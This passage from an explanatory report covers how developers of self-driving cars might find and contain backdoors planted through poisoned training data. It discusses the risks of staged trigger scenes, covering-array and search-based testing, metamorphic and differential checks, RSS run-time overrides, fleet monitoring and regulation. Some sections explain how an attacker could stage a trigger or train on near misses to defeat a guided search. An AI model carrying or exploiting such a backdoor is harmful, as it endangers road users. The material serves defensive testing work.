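That limit is too optimistic, because Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. A version that stays on the road for a month covers about 17 million miles, which weakens the limit to one failure in 5.6 million miles. The miles are also far from independent, because they come from only five metropolitan areas, where the cars pass the same corners every day.

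Mileage used to be a much tighter constraint. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. They expected this to take the fleets of the time decades or even centuries. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

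Waymo has now driven about 200 times as far, 271 million miles, and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is roughly 180 crashes, enough for a reasonable comparison with human drivers. But the average contains almost no information about a scene the cars never encountered. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that dashboards of overall safety figures can downplay difficult edge cases.

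### A scene that occurs once in a billion miles

Suppose a trigger scene occurs naturally once per billion miles. In 100 million miles the expected number of encounters is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

| Miles driven | Chance of meeting the scene at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 271.3 million | 24% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

At 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet would take 15 years to drive 3 billion miles. It would also have to use the same model throughout, because retraining could introduce a backdoor that was not present during the earlier miles.

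Tesla's customers have driven many more miles. By February 2026 they had driven over 8 billion miles with the company's driver-assistance system, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, so they would have met such a scene about eight times. But a driver supervises that system, and if the driver takes over in time, the only trace is one more intervention that somebody has to pick out from all the others.

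These calculations assume that future scenes will occur in the same proportions as past ones. That is roughly true for an ordinary fault, but an attacker can break the assumption by staging the scene that triggers the backdoor.

A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would meet the scene by chance about once in five years. If somebody sets it up on a street that 50 of the fleet's cars use each day, the fleet could meet it 50 times by the evening. The scene's natural frequency therefore determines how likely road testing is to find the trigger, but doesn't limit how much harm the trigger can do. An assessor who multiplies the severity of a crash by that frequency will underestimate the risk of a deliberate attack.

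A scene's natural frequency can understate the risk if someone can stage the scene, and some triggers are easier to stage than others. Anyone can move traffic cones, but an attacker whose trigger needs heavy snow still has to wait for the weather. A scene that is rare for one fleet may also be common across a country. Infobae puts driving in the US at about 3 trillion miles a year, so a scene that occurs naturally once per billion miles would occur about 3,000 times a year.

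### Counting the combinations

In a simulator the tester also decides which scenes occur. The difficulty is choosing among them. Suppose the tester describes a scene with 30 parameters, such as the weather, the type of junction and the object on the pavement, and gives each one four possible values. The number of ways to set t of these parameters is

C(30, t) × 4ᵗ

where C(30, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters out of 30.

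| Parameters considered together | Possible combinations of settings | Combinations included in one scene |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,960 | 435 |
| 3 | 259,840 | 4,060 |
| 4 | 7,015,680 | 27,405 |
| 5 | about 146 million | 142,506 |
| All 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |

Running every full scene would take about 36,500 years at a million simulations per second. But the last column is encouraging, because each scene tests thousands of smaller combinations. A well-chosen set of scenes can include every pair or every triple with little repetition.

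Such a set is a covering array. The smallest useful example has four parameters with two values each, which makes 16 possible scenes. As NIST notes, five tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

| Test | Cones | Parked lorry | Cyclist | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

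Any two columns contain all four possibilities: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. If the car fails whenever there are cones in the rain, it will fail tests 3 and 4. If it fails only when all four conditions are present, it will pass all five tests.

A t-way array includes every combination of t settings. If a trigger has t elements, all on the tester's list of values, at least one test will contain the whole trigger, even if nobody has thought of that combination. The tester has to count attributes as well as objects. The arrangement of traffic cones that Han and colleagues used has four requirements, so a three-way array might miss it.

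### How many tests an array needs

According to NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n parameters with v values each. Adding parameters is therefore cheap, while adding values or raising t is expensive. In NIST's worked example, a telephone application has nine settings and 172,800 possible configurations:

| Combinations covered | Tests | Share of all configurations |
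|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 29 | 0.02% |
| Triples | 137 | 0.08% |
| Four-way | 625 | 0.4% |
| Five-way | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| Six-way | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Each extra element made the array about four times as large.

For 30 parameters with six values each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists a four-way array of 7,473 tests. Replacing the two extra values with any of the other four makes the same array work for the 30-parameter scene, which has four values per parameter and so needs at most 7,473 tests. Scaling that number by (4/6)⁴ suggests that an array built for four values would need about 1,500. A simulator could easily run that many tests, and they would cover all 7 million four-way combinations.

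Most of the benefit comes from testing each setting equally often. If a simulator picks each parameter's value at random from four options, a scene has a 1 in 4⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of containing a given four-way combination. By the rule of three, about 770 random scenes give a 95% chance of hitting it. The array guarantees a hit, and it is more efficient than random testing when the tester wants every combination. In NIST's example of ten parameters with four values each, 151 tests cover all triples, while random testing needs over 900. Either method would find a given four-way combination far sooner than driving on public roads, where it might turn up once in a billion miles.

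The argument for stopping at a modest t is based on studies of ordinary software. In one NASA application, a single value caused 67% of the failures, and combinations of up to three values accounted for 98%. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* says that all or nearly all known failures involve at most six factors. It attributes a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

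This regularity describes accidental mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose how many conditions a trigger depends on. The better reason to expect a small number of conditions is that intricate triggers seem harder to plant reliably, though the evidence for that is mixed.

### What combination tests have found in driving software

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to Apollo 6, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. The tool starts with a list of conditions and rules about which ones cannot occur together. It generates outline scenes that cover as many combinations as possible, then places each outline on a suitable stretch of map and gives the other road users exact positions and speeds. In the tests, Apollo failed to make simple right turns, accelerated uncomfortably and drove dangerously in some situations.

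Some of these faults were ordinary, such as a car being unable to turn right, which would soon show up on the road. The tool also focuses on planning and control, so it would not trigger a backdoor in the part of the system that reads camera images.

A comparison by Klück and colleagues (2023) gives better evidence about the method itself. According to NIST's quotation from the study, three-way testing found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random testing and guided search each missed some in at least some experiments. All three methods could reveal faulty behaviour. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) mentions that arrays have also been used for narrower tasks, including three-way tests of lane changes and regression testing, which checks whether a new software version has broken something that used to work.

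These studies looked at driving functions with ordinary faults, so they don't show how often an array would expose a backdoor carefully hidden in a trained model. A fair trial would give testers a mixture of clean and backdoored driving models, as TrojAI did with scanners, and count how many of the backdoored ones the testers found with a fixed number of simulations.

NIST's methods can also identify which combinations existing tests have covered. A developer could use them to find the combinations missing from its driving logs and simulate those first.

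### Where the list of parameters falls short

A covering array includes only the scene elements that testers have listed. If "cyclist" is a parameter but the colour of the cyclist's jacket is not, every simulated cyclist may wear the same grey, and a trigger that depends on a yellow jacket would then never appear. Testers can add elements from accident records, a safety standard such as ISO 21448, or the fleet's own footage, but the list will still be incomplete. Adding some elements requires few extra tests because the size of the array grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

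Testers can also remove the trigger from the tests by accident. Array software lets them exclude impossible combinations, and NIST points out that a team may also exclude ones it considers unnecessary. A combination is safe to exclude only if it is physically impossible, such as a car that is both parked and overtaking. If the team excludes a snowplough beside an ice-cream van because it never expects to see them together, it removes the kind of scene that someone could stage.

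Positions are harder to test because they vary continuously. Suppose a cone activates a backdoor only if it stands within a particular square metre, and the simulator places it at random in an area of 80 square metres. Each run then has a 1 in 80 chance of putting the cone there, so by the rule of three the tester needs about 240 placements per scene, or 360,000 runs for 1,500 scenes. At 30 seconds per run, 100 computers could finish them in 30 hours.

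If each of two cones has to be in a particular square metre, the chance falls to 1 in 6,400, and the same computers would need about 100 days. A tester could instead list more positions as separate values, but going from four values to eight for every parameter makes a four-way array about 16 times larger. The difficulty depends heavily on how precise real triggers are. Chen and colleagues' backdoor fired at almost any normal speed, which makes a tester more likely to set it off.

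Order and timing cause a similar problem. A list of what was present at the junction where the police officer was hidden would omit the sequence of events that led to Waymo's crash. A tester can add parameters for when each thing happens, but even five events can occur in 120 different orders.

Finally, the model may not recognise simulated objects as it does real ones. If it does not recognise the simulator's cones, a backdoor that responds to cones will stay dormant, and the model will pass the test despite having the backdoor. If the model recognises each of four simulated elements 90% of the time, independently, it recognises all four in only 66% of runs. Before trusting the results, the developer should check that the model responds to each simulated object on its own much as it does to the real one.

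The backdoor may not fire every time either. If it fires in 57% of encounters, as it did with the single cone in photographs, one run with the trigger present has a 43% chance of missing it. Four independent runs reduce that chance to about 3%.

### Searching for growing danger

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) contrasts covering arrays, which don't use the results of earlier tests, with guided search, which uses them to choose the next scene. The tester defines a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between the car and anything else. The software changes a scene slightly, runs it again, and keeps the change if the gap shrinks.

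Fuzzing makes these changes at random and builds on the promising ones. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train a second model, which controls the surrounding traffic and is rewarded for bringing the car closer to a collision. The reward is usually also higher for likely events, because the aim is to find the most probable way to crash. That suits ordinary safety work but steers the search away from improbable scenes that somebody could stage.

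In tests of an industrial vision-based driving system, Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) found 78% more distinct critical scenes with a guided search that learned from its results than with a simpler evolutionary search, according to NIST's summary. PlanFuzz, which also uses guided search, uncovered needless stops in open-source planners.

The method works only if danger grows before the failure happens. The table shows invented gaps for two cars as a search builds a dangerous scene from four elements.

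| Elements in place | Smallest gap, ordinary weakness | Smallest gap, well-isolated backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 1 | 2.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 2 | 1.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 0.8 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 | Collision | Collision |

In the middle column, each correct step changes the result, which the software can use to guide its search. In the right-hand column, nothing changes until the scene is complete, so the search is no better than guessing.

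Random testing can find small triggers. If a scene has 30 parameters with four possible values each, there are 90 ways to change one setting, so a search guided by warning signs needs at most 90 runs for each element of the trigger, or 360 for four elements. Random scenes contain a given four-element trigger once in every 256 runs on average. For eight elements, the guided search needs at most 720 runs and random testing about 65,000. The lack of warning signs therefore makes complicated triggers, and triggers with exact positions, harder to find by a much larger factor than simple ones.

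Chen and colleagues' model often reacted to part of its trigger unless they trained it on near-miss examples. Such partial reactions should help guide a search towards the full trigger, but an attacker who trains the model on near misses may leave much less evidence to guide it.

Earlier signs may appear inside the model. A planner might give a sudden left turn a probability of 0.1% in an ordinary scene and 2% when part of the trigger is present. A search guided by these probabilities could get closer to the full trigger while the car still drives perfectly. This is speculative, because training on scenes with only part of the trigger would lower the probabilities too.

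Testers can combine methods. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) used covering arrays for discrete parameters, then guided search for continuous ones. For a trigger made of objects, the array could supply the right objects and the search could move them around. The search would still need the driving system's behaviour to change somewhat as the objects approached the right positions.

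### Judging a manoeuvre without knowing the right answer

After running an array of 1,500 scenes, testers face the harder task of deciding what the car should have done in each one. NIST calls this the oracle problem. A collision is easy to detect automatically, but a car that leaves its lane on an empty road may hit nothing. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to the simulation tool that Tuncali and colleagues developed, includes an example that runs a two-way array without evaluating the paths the cars took.

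Metamorphic testing avoids the question by comparing two runs. The tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the manoeuvre stays the same. If y(t) is the car's sideways position at time t in the original scene, and y′(t) is its position after somebody adds a rubbish bin on the pavement, the test measures

D = the largest value of |y′(t) − y(t)|

A careful car might move over by a few centimetres. If D is more than a metre, someone should review the scene. This check doesn't require testers to define a perfect path in advance. They can set the limit by running the same scene many times without changes and measuring how much D varies.

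Testers can run each scene from a covering array twice, once as it is and once with all the irrelevant roadside objects removed, keeping the road, traffic, signs and signals the same. This is more efficient than adding one object, such as a bin, to an ordinary street, which will rarely complete a trigger because the other elements have to be there already. Testing 1,500 scenes this way takes 3,000 runs. Comparing the two versions should expose any trigger that needs at least one of the removed objects, provided the full trigger appears in the original scene and the backdoor activates.

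The rule for which changes in driving are acceptable should allow the car to slow down for a parked van, since the van can hide a child. But if the tester therefore ignores every change in speed, a backdoor that brakes hard on a freeway will pass the test. A separate limit on sudden braking would catch it.

Signs, signals and other vehicles need different rules, because adding one to a scene should often change the manoeuvre. A tester can still require that a car stopped at a red light stay stopped whatever else appears on the pavement, or that an extra warning sign not make the car speed up. Each rule covers only part of the possible behaviour, and the rules together may miss a trigger made entirely of traffic signals.

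Differential testing compares how two models drive in the same scene. If one stays in its lane and the other turns left, at least one is probably wrong, though sometimes both manoeuvres are safe. Testers don't need to list the objects that should be irrelevant to driving, so they can use this method for triggers made of signs or moving cars.

Agreement between two driving models is stronger evidence against a backdoor if they rely on different data suppliers, annotation firms and pretrained models. A different architecture alone is not enough, because both models could still have the same backdoor. Few developers have a second model that independent, but most can compare a new release with the previous one. This would reveal a backdoor introduced by the latest data, as long as the tests include its trigger. It would also have been a good way to look for Waymo's school-bus fault, which came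 with a particular release.

Models without backdoors disagree most in unusual scenes. If two models choose different manoeuvres in 3% of 10,000 rare scenes, people have 300 cases to review, and most will be ordinary errors or scenes where either manoeuvre is acceptable. The review is still useful because every error that reviewers find is worth correcting, whether it was planted or accidental.

With either kind of comparison, the tester can judge the result without guessing the trigger. But the trigger still has to appear in a tested scene, which depends on the array, the search or luck.

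### Removing one element at a time

Once a test produces an odd manoeuvre, finding the cause is much easier. The tester repeats the scene with one element missing and sees whether the car returns to normal.

Suppose a simulated car drifts 1.9 metres to the left at roadworks where the cones happen to be arranged as in Han and colleagues' experiment. The results below are invented.

| Change to the scene | Sideways drift |
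|---|---|
| None | 1.9 m |
| Remove the parked lorry | 1.9 m |
| Remove the temporary sign | 1.8 m |
| Make the road dry | 1.9 m |
| Remove the upright cone | 0.1 m |
| Remove the fallen cone | 0.1 m |

The lorry, the sign and the wet road don't seem to matter, while each cone appears to be necessary. Next the tester varies the cones themselves. If the drift disappears when the fallen cone is stood upright, or when the pair is moved to another lane, the failure also depends on that detail. In the last run, the tester places the two cones on an empty road. If the car still drifts, the cones are sufficient to cause the failure. A dozen runs like these would supply the test missing from Han and colleagues' study, though only for one scene.

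A single run per row is enough only if the car behaves the same way each time. If the backdoor fires in 57% of runs, one normal run after removing the lorry could easily be chance. Five normal runs in a row would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time, so the tester should run each changed scene at least five times.

Removing elements one by one also fails when the scene contains more of the triggering elements than the backdoor needs. If any two of three cones are enough to trigger it, removing one changes nothing, so each cone seems irrelevant. The tester can instead remove elements in groups. Programmers use a similar technique, called delta debugging, to shrink a long input that crashes a program. They remove half of the input, keep whichever half still causes the crash, and try removing smaller pieces if neither does.

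Removing an object from a scene can change more than one thing. Taking away a lorry may also reveal a car behind it, so if the model then drives normally, the reason could be that the lorry is gone or that the car is now visible. Replacing the lorry with another vehicle of the same size would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The earlier tests can narrow the search before anyone removes anything from the failing scene. If a combination of settings appears in a failing test and also in several that passed, it is probably not sufficient to cause the failure. A NIST draft (2021) illustrates this approach by looking for combinations that distinguish failing tests from passing ones. With 30 parameters, one failing scene contains 27,405 four-way combinations, and the passing tests could eliminate many of them without further testing.

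The developer should then repeat the shortest version of the scene on a closed track with real objects. A drift that occurs only with simulated cones may come from how the simulator draws them. If the drift also occurs on the track, the developer has a fault it can reproduce, a short list of conditions to search for in the training data, and a scene to test in every later release.

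## Independent safety checks, fleet monitoring and regulatory evidence

A developer can still limit the harm from a backdoor that gets past curation, model inspection and testing. Another part of the car can block the dangerous manoeuvre, and the developer can withdraw the rest of its fleet after the first failure. Both measures can work even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

### A distance rule as a check on the planned path

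A run-time check compares each path the model proposes with a fixed rule and overrides the model if the path breaks it. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Engineers write the rule by hand, so poisoned training data cannot change it.

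Under RSS, the car behind is responsible for leaving a gap large enough that it won't hit the car in front, whatever that car does. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the smallest safe gap:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B.

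Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- The rear car covers 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 metres before it responds, and its speed rises to 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The smallest safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. It changes a lot with the situation:

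| Situation, with the car at 20 m/s | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Following a car at the same speed | 43 m |
| The same, but own braking is 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 62 m |
| Approaching a stationary object | 68 m |
| Approaching an oncoming car at the same speed | 136 m |

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that two cars driving towards each other share the responsibility for avoiding a collision. The gap in the last row must therefore cover both cars' stopping distances, assuming that both respond and brake in the same way.

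If the gap becomes too small, the car must make a set response, which in these examples means braking at 4 m/s² or harder. Suppose a backdoored planner keeps going towards a broken-down lorry 65 metres ahead. That is less than 68 metres, so the check overrides the planner and brakes the car. RSS has a similar rule for the gap to the side, which would stop the planner from steering into a car in the next lane.

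*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that RSS eliminates collisions only if everyone on the road follows the rules, and the formula requires known limits on response time, acceleration and braking. It also needs correct distances. If perception places the car ahead at 50 metres when it is at 25, a gap that is far too small will pass the check.

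### Dangerous manoeuvres that keep a safe distance

Many of the unsafe manoeuvres in this field don't involve getting too close to anything, at least to begin with.

| Planted manoeuvre | Does the distance rule stop it? | What else might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering into a car in the next lane | Yes, if perception detects the car | A separate sensor, if perception misses the car |
| Driving into an object ahead | Yes, if perception detects it early enough | A separate sensor, if perception misses the object |
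| Driving between cones into an empty closed lane | No | A rule about closed lanes |
| Running a red light at an empty junction | No | A rule about signals |
| Braking hard on a clear road | No | A limit on braking without a detected reason |
| Driving towards a rider whom perception has missed | No | A separate sensor |

A rule that checks only the gap ahead will always accept hard braking, even when the car behind is too close to stop. Suppose a human driver is following 25 metres behind a self-driving car, and both are travelling at 20 m/s. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The human driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so stopping takes 20 + 20² / 12, or about 53 metres. The driver needed a gap of at least 28 metres and will hit the self-driving car. Under RSS, the driver is responsible for following too closely, but that doesn't prevent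 the collision.

The full version of RSS also has rules about right of way and places with limited visibility, and a developer can add more, such as a rule against crossing the stop line at a red light. These extra rules are harder to apply than the distance rule because good drivers sometimes break them. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, and a driver may have to cross a solid line to get around an overturned lorry. The car will get stuck if the check never allows exceptions, but to allow them the check has to recognise officers and lorries, and it may have to rely on the poisoned model for that.

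### How independent a second opinion is

A safety check that uses the planner's own list of objects can catch a bad plan but not errors in perception. To catch those, a check needs its own view of the road.

Lidar can provide an independent safety check. A simple program can use lidar data to test whether anything solid is in the car's path without identifying it, so the program needs no training data that an attacker could poison. In *BadDreamer*, where the rider vanished from the video forecast, such a program could have stopped the car for a real rider. It would not detect the colour of a traffic light, though, and it might brake for a cloud of steam.

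Having several sensors doesn't automatically give this protection. One trained component of Waymo's system combines camera, lidar and radar data. If somebody poisoned the labels used to train a component like that, it could learn to ignore a rider whom all three sensors had recorded.

A second trained model gives some protection, but less if it shares data, labels or a pretrained model with the first. Suppose a second model catches 99% of the errors planted in the first, so that one in 100 gets through. If the same poisoned source had affected both models in 5% of cases, and the second model missed all of those, the share that gets through would be

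0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

A small overlap makes the protection six times weaker.

Research on ordinary software gives some reason to expect separately built systems to have overlapping failures. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Driving models probably have a similar problem with rare scenes, because they all have few examples to learn from.

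None of the experiments on driving backdoors paired the poisoned model with a separately trained one, so they did not measure this overlap. A developer could measure it by planting a backdoor in a test copy of its own model and counting how often the second system prevents the manoeuvre.

A stored map is another source of information that a poisoned driving model can't change. It can show that a road is straight when the lane detector reports a bend. But some developers are moving away from detailed maps. In October 2026, Japan presented a paper on end-to-end systems to a UN working group. The paper listed less dependence on such maps as an advantage because it makes the systems cheaper to deploy, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Moving away from maps would also remove one of the few independent checks on where the lanes are. Even where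 a map exists, it's least reliable at roadworks.

If the check conflicts with the model's output, the car usually has to slow down or stop. This works well on a quiet street but poorly in the fast lane of a freeway. Someone who knows the trigger could also use it to block a road with stopped cars, even if the check prevents every crash.

### Watching for repeated failures

A fleet operator, unlike an ordinary driver, can compare what many cars did at the same place. A single unexplained swerve is weak evidence, but several at one junction on the same day are hard to explain by chance.

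Suppose cars in a fleet swerve for no clear reason once in every 10,000 passes through a junction. The fleet uses 100,000 junctions, and 50 of its cars pass through each one a day. The expected number of swerves at a given junction is then 0.005 a day.

| Alarm rule | Chance at one junction in a day | False alarms across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| At least two swerves | 1 in 80,000 | About 1.25 a day |
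| At least three swerves | 1 in 48 million | About one every 16 months |

Staff could easily review one or two alarms a day, so waiting for a third swerve would save little work and put another car at risk. In practice there would be more alarms, because new roadworks can make many cars behave oddly at once, but those alarms would be useful too.

The cars must report failures quickly. If 50 cars reach the junction evenly over 24 hours, they arrive about half an hour apart. If each one sends a message as soon as it swerves, staff could close the junction to the fleet after two or three failures. If the company waits to read its logs overnight, all 50 cars will already have driven through.

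An attacker could set up the trigger, cause one failure, remove the trigger, and do the same across town the next week. The failures would not cluster in any one place, so the operator would have to group them by what was in the scene, as a curator does with training clips.

The choice of measure also matters. Another paper on GlobalAutoRegs, from the European Commission, tested early warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the estimated time to a collision had an AUC of 0.832. Both measures help identify a driver who follows too closely, but they would miss a car that enters an empty closed lane, and a precise backdoor might give no warning before its trigger appears. Recording how often and where the run-time check overrules the model would be a more direct measure.

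### One model in every car

Cars that run the same driving model share its backdoor, so an attacker who learns that the trigger works on one car can expect it to work on the others, in every city where the company operates. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, so an arrangement of cones that confuses one driver will not usually confuse the next 50.

Fleets are also growing. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the US reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035.

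A developer can reduce this exposure by first releasing a new version to a small part of the fleet. If the updated cars behave differently from the others at the same junction, the developer has found a fault before it spreads. But a small group is unlikely to meet a rare scene in a few weeks, so the method works better for common faults.

After a suspicious failure, the operator can avoid the location, stop driving near a type of object such as cones, or suspend a whole service, as Waymo did with freeway trips in November 2026. Avoiding the location disrupts service the least, but an attacker can move the objects. Returning to the previous software version helps only if that version doesn't have the backdoor. If somebody poisoned the data a year ago, every version since then may have it.

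### Checking that a repair removed the cause

Once the fleet is safe, engineers can replay the scene, remove elements one at a time to find what caused the failure, and search the training data for similar clips before they retrain the model. Retraining may teach the model to handle only the recorded incident and leave the rest of the backdoor in place.

The invented results below show what that would look like for two repairs. In the first, the developer only adds correct clips of the incident. In the second, it removes the poisoned clips and retrains from a version that was never trained on them.

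| Test scene | Failures before repair | After adding correct clips | After removing the poisoned clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the incident | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same objects at another junction | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same objects at night | 41 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Similar objects in other colours | 38 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

A developer who ran only the replay would think both repairs had worked. The varied scenes must also be new to the model, because a model can memorise test scenes that appeared in its retraining data. Even the last column is limited evidence, because with no failures in 150 varied scenes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 independent scenes with no failures.

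The backdoor can also return through other models used in training. If a large teacher model learned it, a newly trained student may copy it, and a poisoned labelling model may produce the same wrong labels again. The developer should check those models and everything else that came from the same source, since whoever planted the trigger may have planted others.

A UN working group's draft on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system. The manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess it again, then deliver it through a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. Waymo's continuing school-bus violations show why testing should go on after the update.

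### What standards and laws require

The main standards and laws treat safety and security separately, but poisoned training data is a problem for both, so most of them cover it only implicitly.

| Standard or law | Main requirement | Coverage of poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazardous scenarios in a system that works as designed | Not at all, as an attack |
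| ISO/PAS 8800 | Argue that AI in a road vehicle poses no unreasonable risk | By implication |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life | By implication |
| UN Regulation 155 | Obtain approval for a vehicle's cybersecurity | By implication |
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Show that an ADS is safe and monitor it in use | By implication |
| US Commerce rule on connected vehicles | Exclude certain software linked to China or Russia | Not directly |

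ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a broken part or an attack. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is low enough. In the standard, a triggering condition is whatever in a scene sets off hazardous behaviour.

A planted trigger begins as part of an unknown hazardous scenario, so a tester following the standard might find it. But the standard doesn't cover cybersecurity threats, which are addressed in other documents. A developer could therefore judge the risk from a scene acceptable because the scene almost never occurs, without considering that someone might stage it deliberately.

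ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in safety-related vehicle systems. Its scope, as given in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A swerve triggered by a backdoor would be an inadequate output, and the document also has a section on data. But the scope statement doesn't mention deliberate tampering, so it covers backdoors only by implication.

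ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to identify what an attacker might target, estimate the risk and reduce it, including in parts that come from suppliers. A manufacturer can apply this to its training data, but the standard deals with vehicle electronics and software in general. An engineer could follow it without considering that an attack might come through an annotation firm.

**UN Regulation 155**, which countries negotiate through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), turns similar ideas into law where countries apply it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, says the regulation's requirements map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. The text itself, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), never mentions AI, training data or poisoning.

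Several provisions still apply to poisoned data by implication. Manufacturers must manage risks from suppliers and assess both the threats on a standard list and "any other relevant risk". Poisoned data could fit any of three threats on that list: abuse of privileges by staff, supplies engineered to enable an attack, and software manipulated before an otherwise sound update process begins.

The countermeasures fit less well. The one listed for software manipulated before an update is a secure update procedure, which would deliver a poisoned model exactly as the developer built it. The authority also tests only a sample, focused on the risks the manufacturer's own assessment rated as high, so it may not test for poisoned data if the manufacturer never considered it. Manufacturers must monitor vehicles continually and report at least once a year, which could help after an attack.

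UN Regulation 185 will be the UN's first regulation for the approval of complete automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June. They were not yet law in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take 13 objections, based on The Korea Herald's figure of 62 parties. More than half of the parties voted in June, and all of those approved it, so the regulation looks likely to enter into force in January 2027.

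The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also record safety data and report serious events. An assessor could ask about poisoned data under any of these headings, but the approach leaves much to the manufacturer's judgement and to whether the assessor thinks to ask.

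The US, Canada and China don't belong to the agreement behind Regulation 185. They voted for a parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation 26, which doesn't require countries to recognise one another's approvals. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles restricts cars whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies with certain links to China or Russia. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027. Excluding these suppliers removes some ways to plant a backdoor, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check a dataset. It covers software that runs in the car, and it's unclear whether a firm that only labels images would count as developing that software. It also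 wouldn't stop a dishonest annotator in any other country.

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning, but its requirements for high-risk AI mostly don't apply directly to vehicles that go through the EU's approval system. A draft by the UN's working group on AI lists data poisoning among the risks of managing data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft offers examples of good practice but imposes no duties. The group plans to submit a formal version in June 2027.

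An October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands would go further by requiring manufacturers to have a management system for AI that covers data, training, testing and changes to the model. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, this would avoid the need for a new approval after every model update. That would be convenient for developers who retrain often, but each update can introduce new poisoned data, so the authority would depend heavily on the quality of the company's own checks.

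### A safety claim that a developer could defend

No developer can honestly claim that its model contains no backdoor. The theorem on undetectable backdoors rules out a scanner that could prove it in general, and tests cover only some scenes. A safety case can still make narrower claims that an assessor could check. Here is what an invented one might contain:

| Subject | Claim | What remains unexamined |
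|---|---|---|
| Routes into the data | People at two separate firms labelled every clip in the rare-scene set, and the company can trace each label to a person | A pretrained image model from outside, and manoeuvres staged in front of the cameras |
| Combinations tested | The model drove safely in simulated scenes that contained every four-way combination of 30 listed parameters | Larger combinations, exact positions, and details not on the list, such as clothing colour |
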